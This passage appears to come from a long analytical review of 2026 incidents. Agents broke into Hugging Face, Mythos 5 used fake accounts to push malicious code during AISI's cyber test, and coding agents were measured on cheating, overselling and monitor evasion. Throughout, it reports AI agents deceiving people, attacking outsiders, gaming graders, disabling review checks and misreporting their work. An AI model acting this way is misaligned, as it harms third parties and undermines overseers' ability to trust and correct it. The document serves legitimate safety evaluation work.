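OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role on 21 July, saying that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions and were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. METR concluded instead that the agents could already produce the answers, and that most of them attacked to learn how to convince the grader. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, identifies this as a main finding.

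METR's evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An LLM judge labeled 97 of them as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other runs. It classified the grader as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not check these labels closely, and the motives overlap, since a record of an earlier run could reveal both a solution and how the grader had treated it. But the agents had a way to calculate their flags before the attack began, which supports METR's interpretation.

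OpenAI only partly adopted this view in its August publications. The summary describes the agents' mistaken reasoning about the grader and notes that their efforts did not improve their scores. The technical report still mainly says that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

METR's independence had limits. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions with METR, and could remove confidential details, though METR says that any removal important to the conclusions is noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the transcripts. OpenAI had more data but was investigating its own failure. Neither organization has published the agents' exact prompt, which would help outsiders judge how clearly it forbade what the agents did.

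The known extent of the incident grew with each disclosure. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. At a security conference on 5 August, it revealed the message board and the activity since May. The August reports described attacks on OpenAI's own systems. These attacks continued until 19 July and gave agents administrator access to a research cluster. That day, agents running a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain control of it. A problem can therefore continue after the run in which it started if agents leave behind material that later agents can use.

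OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Press reports in October, summarised by Financiarul, counted the case among more than 100 incidents in which agents from leading laboratories had left their test environments and attacked outside organisations.

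### What the group could do that one agent could not

METR concludes that the agents using the board reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability, even a long-lived one, probably could not have reached. OpenAI likewise says that by pooling their work, the agents achieved much more than any one of them might have alone.

The claim is most convincing for experiments in which an agent puts itself at risk. An agent that stops when it submits cannot observe its own grading and use the result, and one that destroys its own machine cannot try again. In either case, at least one other agent has to survive and learn from the outcome.

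The evidence is weaker for the intrusion itself. One agent found both the credentials and the flaw that exposed files, and another was the first to run commands on the servers. The board let hundreds of others repeat and extend these steps within hours, which made the attack faster and wider. But nobody tested how far a single agent would get with the same total budget, and in Anthropic's bug search, a fairer comparison removed much of the swarm's apparent lead.

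METR acknowledges that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goals. New agents picked up a false belief about the grader from the group's shared knowledge, along with the useful discoveries. The group spent days trying to defeat a test that a lone agent would have passed by working out its flag and submitting it.

### Does safe behaviour carry over to groups?

Anderson argues that many safety properties do not carry over from individual agents to groups, and that a group may have a dangerous ability that none of its members has. He cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible, meaning that it does not accept human correction, even when each agent is corrigible. If this is right, a developer cannot show that a group is safe by testing its agents one at a time.

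The OpenAI incident only partly supports this. Most of the agents were already trying to cheat when they found the board, so this was not a case of safe agents becoming unsafe as a group. The group did make the consequences worse by spreading credentials, techniques and reasons to continue. Anderson calls his claims about the incident somewhat speculative.

His other main example fits the argument better. In 2025, a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude to divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate sub-agents. Each sub-agent could behave acceptably on the information it had while the whole operation did harm. But people designed this division of work, so the case shows that agents acting acceptably can be dangerous as a group, but it doesn't show that agents will organize themselves that way.

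Groups can also restrain their members, as the veto on the email showed, so the incident does not establish that groups are generally less safe than individuals. It does give developers good reason to test groups separately. Anderson notes that AI companies' system cards contain very few evaluations of groups.

He also recommends monitoring a group of agents with a model from a different family, because copies of one model can fail together. A monitor built on the same model could accept the agents' excuses. METR saw a mild form of this when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to review the transcripts. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it did not clearly report that an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a misleading description.

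## Unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of a UK government cyber test

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the British government's AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. Agents in the test began targeting people who had nothing to do with it, twelve days after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that it had never seen unprompted autonomy and deception appear so clearly outside a simulation.

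Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a cyber range, a simulated company network. AISI was comparing an existing range with a new one. It kept the agents on virtual machines, separate from its other systems, but gave them open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, reached the internet only after their isolation failed.

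### Four kinds of action

AISI highlights four kinds of behaviour among the 19 actions.

| What agents did | Aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted malicious code to a public software project, using false identities | To reach a machine in the range that the agent thought would install the software | The maintainer rejected the code |
| Sent messages and files to real people | To get the code approved or run | The attempts failed |
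| Hid instructions for other people's AI coding assistants | To make those assistants run harmful code | One suspicious outsider tested the code in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access |
| Left messages and an account for other agents | To get help with the same challenge | Later agents found and used them |

A single Mythos 5 agent did most of this. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes how it spent 34 hours on the software project. The agent based its plan on the project's name, which happened to match a word from the range's fictional theme. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong.

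The account-sharing happened in a separate Mythos 5 run. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent deliberately published its login details for other agents in the same test and later added written instructions for coordinating. It used GitHub, where anyone could have found the account, whereas the agents on OpenAI's message board left things for one another in a store inside the company.

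GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one run, in which the agent set up attack tools on the open internet to reach the range from outside. The attack failed because of a technical mistake.

### Why the run is the unit to count

The number of actions depends on how investigators divide up what an agent did. According to a reader's summary of the technical report, posted under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the most serious run contained seven of the 19 actions. These included hiding the agent's identity, attacking the software project and sending deceptive emails, all as part of one plan. An investigator could reasonably have counted them as one action or as twenty. Once an agent has committed to such a plan, further actions are much more likely, so they add little evidence about how often agents go out of scope in the first place.

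Each of the 122 runs has a clear beginning and end, and each either contained an out-of-scope action or did not. The number of actions helps describe how far a run went, but dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs does not give a probability.

Ten of 122 runs is 8.2%. To show how much chance could have affected that figure, we can calculate a 95% interval, which is a range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson method suits small counts:

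[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 10/122, *n* is 122, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives (0.0977 ± 0.0512) / 1.0315, or about 4.5% to 14.4%.

The same calculation can be done for each model. AISI's totals imply that Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms this.

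| Model | Runs | Out-of-scope runs | Rate | 95% interval | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% | 19 |

The overall rate depends on the mix of models tested. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the rate would have been about 21%.

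Mythos 5 probably went out of scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two had the same underlying rate and every run were independent, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of their ten out-of-scope runs only about 2% of the time. But The Hacker News cautions that AISI did not present the split as a comparison and has not established that the conditions matched. One model may have faced the harder range or a faulty prompt more often.

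### When one run affects the next

The runs were not independent, although all these intervals assume they were. Later agents found and used what an earlier agent had left on GitHub, so one agent's decision could turn several runs into out-of-scope runs.

Dependence of this kind usually makes an estimate less precise than it looks. For illustration, if the 122 runs carried only as much information as 61 independent ones, the interval around 8.2% would widen to about 3.6% to 17.8%. The actual loss of precision depends on how many runs had contact with the leftover material and how strongly it influenced them.

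A wider interval doesn't correct the rate itself. If three runs went out of scope only because the agents found the earlier agent's account, AISI would have counted 7 of 122, or 5.7%, by keeping the runs completely separate. But some of the agents that reused the account might have gone out of scope anyway.

To measure how often isolated agents take unsanctioned actions, an evaluator has to remove everything each run leaves behind, including accounts on outside services, before the next run begins. If that is no longer possible, the analysis can treat linked runs as a single cluster. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, but only after the incident.

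### The faulty prompt

Some runs on the new range received the instructions for the old one by mistake. Those instructions prohibited access to a part of the network that the intended solution required, so the task looked impossible. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs where it had faulty instructions. These are not the same 10 runs as those with out-of-scope actions on the internet. The attempts were attacks on part of the simulated network and harmed nobody.

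The mistake seems to have encouraged rule-breaking, as impossible tasks did in ImpossibleBench and at OpenAI. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because AISI says that in some runs the agent acted against real people even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. Comparing the rate of internet actions in the 10 Mythos 5 runs that had the faulty prompt with the rate in the other 33 on the same range would give a fair estimate of the prompt's effect.

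### Rules that nobody wrote down

AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or to limit what they did on the internet. It says such instructions had not previously seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. The security expert Bruce Schneier read the published prompt and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking them, like a genie that grants a wish too literally.

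Schneier's reading fits the fact that the prompt contained nothing about the internet. But in seven runs Mythos 5 tried a route its instructions prohibited, so a written rule doesn't always stop it. An action can also be unacceptable when no rule forbids it. A penetration tester hired to attack one company's network would not need a written ban on deceiving strangers at another.

Experimental evidence suggests that explicit rules help. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack on the software project from a point just before the agent submitted its code. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample when the researchers gave it extensive evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples (12%), which is still a high failure rate for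 such a plain instruction. The researchers put the ban in a summary of the agent's earlier work, and it might have worked better in the original prompt.

### Did the agent think the people were fictional?

In its reasoning, the Mythos 5 agent called the people it was targeting "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, the incident would be mainly a factual error. The evidence for that belief is mixed, because the agent also reasoned at one point that GitHub was probably real.

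Järviniemi and colleagues tested the explanation with their replays:

1. They condensed the transcript with the same summarising step that the original harness had used.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model carry on from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator invented the results of its commands, so nothing reached the real internet.
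4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but the additions did not make it attack less often. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and actions in most of the other models they tested, though not in Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked in these replays.

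These results make it unlikely that the model made an honest mistake. They don't rule out that it held one view when questioned and acted on another during a long task, since the two situations differ. The researchers suspect that alignment training carried over better to answering questions than to long tasks, but they had no access to the training records that could confirm this.

The researchers also argue that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching whichever conclusion allowed it to continue. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for Claude, although a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

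That one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer really was a person, so arguments for that conclusion were less likely to be invalid. The comparison between models is more convincing. Mythos 5 made these errors more often than less capable Anthropic models, which suggests that lack of ability did not cause them. In many of the replayed attacks, the models never mentioned possible harm to real people, so they did not need to believe the people were fictional to proceed.

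In four earlier cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Claude therefore had much better reason to think its targets were fictional than a model that AISI had knowingly put online.

### Persistence

AISI's basic explanation is that the agent did all this to complete its task. The system prompt instructed agents not to give up if their first approach failed. The Mythos 5 agent tried permitted methods first, then turned to the software project and continued until it had used up its token budget. According to the reader's summary, Mythos 5 did not retrieve the data in any of its out-of-scope runs.

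To see how common the behaviour is, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Each begins with a summary of failed attempts, so the agent is already stuck, and gives it a chance to attack an unrelated outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 0 to 8%. In samples without an attempt, Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while Claude Opus 5 mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope.

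This is evidence that persistence contributed to Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions, since a model that stops only at practical obstacles will go further as it becomes more capable. But every scenario started with failure, so the results don't show how much the failure mattered. The researchers could find out by running the same scenarios with a promising route still open, or without the encouragement to keep trying.

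Anthropic's later models attempted delivery far less often, with Mythos 5.1 doing so in only 0.3% of samples. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed. AISI is less sure, because the later models recognised much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in its reasoning in just 2% of samples. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of samples that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may not predict what it would do on the real internet.

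### What caught the agents, and what changed

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious pull request. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. But the behaviour had started three days earlier, and nobody had built monitoring for the evaluation itself. The malicious code stayed out of the software project because a bystander recognised it and the maintainer rejected it.

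Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI ran agents with their safeguards switched off and no network restrictions, but not that the agents attacked real targets. AISI largely accepts the criticism. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and a review of how it designs evaluations, including checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. It also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. On 1 October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three changes and could resume most evaluations.

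A newer AISI range also had a configuration error. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, but a routing mistake had given them an easier start than AISI intended. They could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. This time the unplanned route stayed inside the simulated network.

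AISI has also arranged to share the July transcripts with METR for independent review. Sorting all 122 runs by the prompt each agent received, and by whether the agent found anything another agent had left behind, would show how much of the 8.2% came from the set-up.

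## Finding unexpected strategies in transcripts

After its July incident, AISI scanned 40,000 older transcripts. One long run may fill millions of tokens, so nobody can closely read a collection that large. Investigators therefore have language models read most of the transcripts, and they check some themselves. Any rate they publish for how common a behavior is depends on what they told the model to look for and how often the model was wrong.

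### From a definition to a count

Hamin and Edelman describe a guide to this work that CAISI helped AISI and other evaluators to write. It begins with preparing the logs, then moves to designing a judge and testing it in a loop. The main steps are:

1. Define the behaviour precisely enough that two readers would usually agree. "The agent was dishonest" leaves too much open. "The agent told the user that the tests passed, but the transcript shows a failed test or no test at all" names evidence that a reader can look for.
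2. Sample runs at random, including failed ones. A search for suspicious words finds cases faster, but it can't give a rate.
3. Give each transcript to an LLM judge, along with the definition and examples of what does and does not count. Tell the judge to cite its evidence before it gives a verdict.
4. Have people label some of the same transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compare. A disagreement may come from a careless judge or a vague definition. After revising either one, test again on transcripts that played no part in the revision.
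5. Read the surprising runs in full. These include the most serious flags, the cases where people and the judge disagreed, and runs that succeeded in oddly few steps.

The definition of a behavior can alone change a result greatly. In the investigation of OpenAI's message board, METR found that at least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the grader, were about 50%.

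### Why most flags can be false

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 runs contain a certain behaviour. A judge catches 95% of those runs and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with the behaviour | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Runs without it | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 flags are right, or about one in three. If *p* is the true rate, *s* the share of real cases that the judge catches, and *f* the share of other runs that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

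*sp* / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

The judge wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 runs without the behaviour, or 198 runs, and correctly flags 95% of the 100 runs with it, or 95 runs, so most of its flags are wrong. If 10% of the runs contained the behaviour, 84% of the same judge's flags would be correct.

The judge in this example flags 2.9% of runs, nearly three times the true rate. An investigator who knows both error rates can correct for this. If *q* is the share of runs flagged, then

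*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (0.0293 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.01

When a behaviour is rare, a small error in *f* can change the corrected estimate substantially. If the investigator mistakenly believed that *f* was 2.5%, the estimate would fall from 1% to less than 0.5%.

People can remove false flags fairly easily by reading all 293 flagged runs, but the five missed runs are much harder to find among the 9,707 unflagged ones. A random sample of 300 unflagged runs would miss all five about 86% of the time. To measure what a judge misses, evaluators need transcripts whose correct labels they already know.

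METR (2025) released MALT, a collection of 10,919 labelled transcripts of software and research tasks. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, makes its own labelled transcripts. It uses a language model to insert a chosen failure, at a chosen severity, into a real coding session, and a filter to remove sessions that no longer look plausible. The investigators then know the right label for each session, but a judge may find inserted failures easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

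### Strategies nobody has named yet

A judge that follows a definition will mostly find what the definition describes. METR's first search for deception missed agents that had faked command results in their own transcripts. The investigators came across the faked results during follow-up analysis, wrote a search for them, and found the 96 affected transcripts. Even that search missed a known case of faking by the agent that had started the message board.

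To find a strategy that has no name yet, an investigator can ask an open question about every transcript, such as "How did the agent obtain its answer?" A language model answers the question for each transcript separately, then sorts the answers into groups. People read several transcripts from each group, name any behaviour that seems new, and define it. They can then count how often it occurs in a fresh sample. The smallest groups and the answers that fit nowhere are worth reading too, because a strategy that appears once in a thousand transcripts won't form a large group.

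The search is more precise if the task's designers first list the approaches they expect. The model can then look for successful runs that used none of them. Making the list in advance also guards against hindsight bias.

Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, supports both kinds of search. Its built-in agent answers broad questions about a collection of runs, such as why an agent keeps failing a benchmark. Other functions turn a vague idea like "cheating" into a detailed procedure for a judge, and record people's labels. In one example, Transluce has a model check each transcript for attempts to open files that don't exist and describe why the agent tried. A second step groups the descriptions by cause. Another example searches only failed runs for faults in the environment, which can reveal that a task was impossible.

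AISI worked with Meridian Labs, a software developer, on Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that applies "scanners" to thousands of transcripts at once. Each scanner extracts one kind of information, using either a language model or a search for a fixed pattern, such as a particular command. Searching for a fixed pattern takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it misses anything phrased differently. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool also reads Claude Code sessions, handles transcripts with several agents, and measures a scanner's accuracy against examples that people have labelled. Labelling these examples is the slow part of the work.

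### Cheating in AISI's cyber tests

In July 2026, before its incident with the 122 runs, AISI published a study of cheating by five models in its cybersecurity evaluations. The agents had to find a hidden flag in a simulated environment, and each task had a defined scope and rules. Nobody prompted the agents to cheat. An LLM judge read each run's reasoning and actions, labelled individual actions, and decided whether the agent had tried to cheat at any point.

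The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model. The intervals below use the same formula as those for the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11.3–17.5% |
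| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 9.9–15.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 8.8–14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 6.8–12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5.7–10.6% |

GPT-5.4 very probably attempted to cheat more often than Mythos Preview on these tasks, but neighbouring models in the table are too close to rank. If the same task was run several times, the intervals understate the uncertainty.

According to The Decoder, the OpenAI models mostly searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems that were not the target, while the Claude models more often got around their sandbox restrictions. Some agents tried several methods in one run.

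AISI revised the judge several times to reduce false flags. It then estimated how many cases the judge missed by testing it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, but did not publish the estimate. The test may have been too easy, because cases people find by hand are likely to be more obvious.

AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because the judge may have missed some cheating. They are lower bounds only if there are fewer false flags than missed cases. Correcting for the error rates in the worked example would lower GPT-5.4's rate from 14.1% to 13.0% and Mythos Preview's from 7.8% to 6.2%, without changing the ranking.

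AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability score. To its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated those scores.

### What agents report about their own cheating

Asking an agent whether it cheated would take less work than reading its transcripts, but when AISI tried this, the models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts. They described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Often they reported the action accurately but called it permitted, and AISI thinks they may sometimes have genuinely misunderstood the rules. A self-report can therefore fail even when an agent hides nothing, because it depends on what the agent considers cheating.

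The chain of thought was also incomplete. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases. This model adjusts how much reasoning it writes for each action and often writes none. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. A judge that read only the reasoning could therefore have caught at most 13% of Opus 4.7's cheating and 60% of Sol's.

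The true shares of silent cheating could be even higher. AISI's judge used the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, so it was probably more likely to miss cheating that the agent had not written about. AISI also lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the judge may have had less to read for those models and missed more of their cheating. This is another reason not to rely on small differences between the rates.

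Written reasoning is still useful when an agent produces it. In some runs, the agent considered whether an action would count as cheating and then took it anyway, which rules out the explanation that it had never noticed the rule.

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites a more encouraging figure from Thaman's benchmark, where 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. The review was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI. It also describes how models can learn to hide such rationales and keep hacking if developers penalise them during training for reasoning about a hack.

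### Overstated success in 8,600 real sessions

Tests give agents unusual tasks, and an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, instead examined about 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for their own work. Most of the sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's staff.

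One of the two behaviours the study measured was "overselling", where a reasonable user who read only the agent's messages would think the work was more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. The judge collected the agent's claims and looked for the evidence behind each one. A claim counted as overselling if the evidence contradicted it, or if the agent said it had verified something it had never checked, unless the agent had disclosed that specific gap.

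"Monitor evasion" meant that the agent weakened a check on its own work without the user's permission, for instance by skipping a required review or loosening a failing test. This counted even if the agent told the user afterwards. Fixing a test that was itself wrong did not count.

Transluce called a case severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case of overselling, the tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty answers. The agent wrote choices the user had never made into a file that other agents would treat as settled. In a severe case of evasion, an agent removed the requirement for a review, merged its own code and then restored the requirement. In a milder case, an agent listed a menu link as "verified working" although it could not log in to see the page.

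| Sessions | Behaviour | Number judged | All cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce staff | Overselling | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Transluce staff | Monitor evasion | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The severe rates of nearly 2% in Transluce's summary apply only to SWE-chat, though the summary presents them as if they covered all 8,600 sessions. Across both sets, the severe rate is about 1.1% for each behaviour.

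The rates in the two sets differ too much for either to be quoted as the rate for coding agents in general. Many sessions have no review process, so the agent has nothing to evade. One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 severe cases of evasion, almost half the total, possibly because that user had written detailed review rules. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on one person's projects, and agents working under such rules may evade them far more often than 1.9% of the time.

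#### How Transluce checked its judge

The judge was Claude Opus 5. Transluce ran early versions of the judge's instructions on 100 randomly chosen sessions, read cases marked severe, and compared the results with a small set that people had labelled. It then had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it. Using a model from another company reduced the risk that both models would make the same mistakes. Staff reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again.

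Transluce published the judge's full instructions but no accuracy figure for it. This gap matters most for the severe cases, because a judge that wrongly marked 1.9% of innocent sessions as severe would produce about the same result even if no severe evasion had occurred. Transluce aimed its checks at this error, so the severe cases are probably mostly real. The milder cases received less scrutiny, so the 34.7% figure is less certain than the 1.8% figure.

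The judge could also miss problems, especially omissions, which Transluce found harder to detect than false statements because proving that an agent never did something requires checking the whole transcript. Transluce decided not to measure laziness for similar reasons. Some verdicts also depended on facts outside the transcript. Agents often justified skipping a failing test by calling the failure old or unrelated, but they seldom checked whether that was true, and Transluce usually couldn't check either because it lacked the full code. Some users may also have been happy to skip the review.

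### METR and Redwood's investigation

AISI and Transluce each examined thousands of separate runs. To investigate the OpenAI incident, researchers from METR and Redwood had to reconstruct how agents in different runs had influenced one another. They had six days on OpenAI's premises to work with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries.

Agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to fit the board's limits, and about 1.05 million of those entries were pieces of 5,855 files. Only about 63,000 were identifiable messages, so counting every entry as a message would have exaggerated the traffic about seventeenfold.

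The first question was whether the transcripts covered the incident. OpenAI initially supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. It later provided 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, which it found with a simple search for agents that had used the board.

To test the larger set, the investigators drew 100 random messages and had an AI analyst try to trace each one to its source. It traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. It traced six more to an agent but not to an action, mostly because part of the transcript was missing. It could not trace the last one.

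METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it. The first figure is somewhat uncertain, because finding 99 authors in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share from about 94.6% to 99.8%. The analyst was also told to keep trying when a search failed, which could encourage false matches. But the 93 matches to an exact action are strong evidence, because anyone with the transcript can compare the action with the message. Investigators can use the same method wherever agents leave messages to find out how many participants are missing.

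#### Relying on AI analysts

The investigators used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol as analysts in twelve searches of all the transcripts, looking for behaviours such as attacking Hugging Face, helping other agents and alerting humans. For each relevant passage, an analyst explained what was happening and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other copies read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, then wrote reports. The investigators themselves read many messages and also read selected parts of the transcripts.

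The analysts made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One analyst left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A classifier that sorted messages by purpose could not reliably distinguish tampering with transcripts from tampering with the grader, so METR merged the two categories.

The analysts' work was difficult to check because they wrote well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings. METR says it had to trust them to a substantial extent. It believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available.

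Bias is harder to correct than random error. One analyst failed to describe a malicious code submission plainly. When METR had a second analyst, running the same model, review the submission, its account was more lenient. It suggested that the first analyst might have overstated the problem, given that other agents on the board had approved the submission. METR noticed no specific lie but could not rule out that the analysts had lied, since the same model had taken part in the attack.

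The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. To test this method, they hid known times and tried to predict them from the others. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds and the worst was about nine hours. But known times tend to occur close together, which made the test easier, so it showed little about the method's accuracy over long stretches without a known time. The estimates also passed a separate check against OpenAI's exact times for 20 actions.

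The most general findings are the most reliable. The conclusion that hundreds of agents joined the attack could be wrong only if there were an implausible number of errors. It also fits the message traffic and Hugging Face's account. The percentages for motives and the descriptions of individual agents depend much more on the analysts' interpretation.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

Whether more capable models cheat more often is unclear, and the main studies disagree.

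| Study | Finding about more capable models |
|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tests | No clear trend |
| Cursor's audit | Generally cheat more, except GPT models |
| ImpossibleBench | Generally cheat more, except Claude models |
| SpecBench | Smaller gap between visible and held-out scores |
| METR's software tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of any public model |

AISI attributes the differences in its tests mainly to how developers train their models, including alignment training. The five models it tested came from two companies, so the tests had little chance of detecting a general trend. METR's result concerns one model in one type of harness. SpecBench is weak evidence against a trend because the gap it measures also includes ordinary programming failures.

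The rate seems to depend more on the tasks than on the model. AISI's rates all fall between 7.8% and 14.1%, but Rogero cites a METR report in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks.

A single cheating rate also combines how often a model gets stuck with how often it tries to cheat when stuck, and greater capability may lower the first while raising the second. Suppose a weaker model gets stuck on 40% of tasks and tries to cheat on a fifth of those, for a rate of 8%. A stronger model gets stuck on only 15% but tries to cheat on half of those, for a rate of 7.5%. The rates are almost equal, although the stronger model is far more likely to try to cheat when it is stuck. Studies could separate the two effects by reporting cheating only for tasks that the model can't solve honestly.

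Sessions from ordinary use don't settle the question either. In SWE-chat, overselling occurred in 62% of 37 sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17% of 46 sessions with Opus 4.7. These samples are small, and people gave the models different work. Transluce says a fair comparison would replay the same tasks with each model.

Comparing versions of one model avoids some of these problems. Rogero describes research by OpenAI and Apollo Research on successive versions of o3. When satisfying the grader conflicted with the wishes of the user or developer, later versions favoured the grader more. This suggests that some training makes a model more inclined to satisfy a grader, but other training can make it less so, and more capable models have usually had more of both.

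There is better evidence that cheating is becoming more elaborate. Rogero traces a progression from simple exploits in old simulations to agents decoding an answer key, extracting hidden tests and attacking Hugging Face. These are selected incidents, and developers gave the later agents more tools, longer runs and wider access, so greater ability is not the only possible cause. Still, a weak model with the same access could not have carried out the later exploits. AISI points out that cheating becomes more dangerous as it becomes more elaborate, even if its frequency stays the same.

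### Reading motives into agents' words

Agents often write as if they had feelings and loyalties. On OpenAI's message board, they expressed excitement at finding one another, called one another peers, and described risky experiments on their own runs as altruistic. Readers can easily interpret such passages as signs of comradeship.

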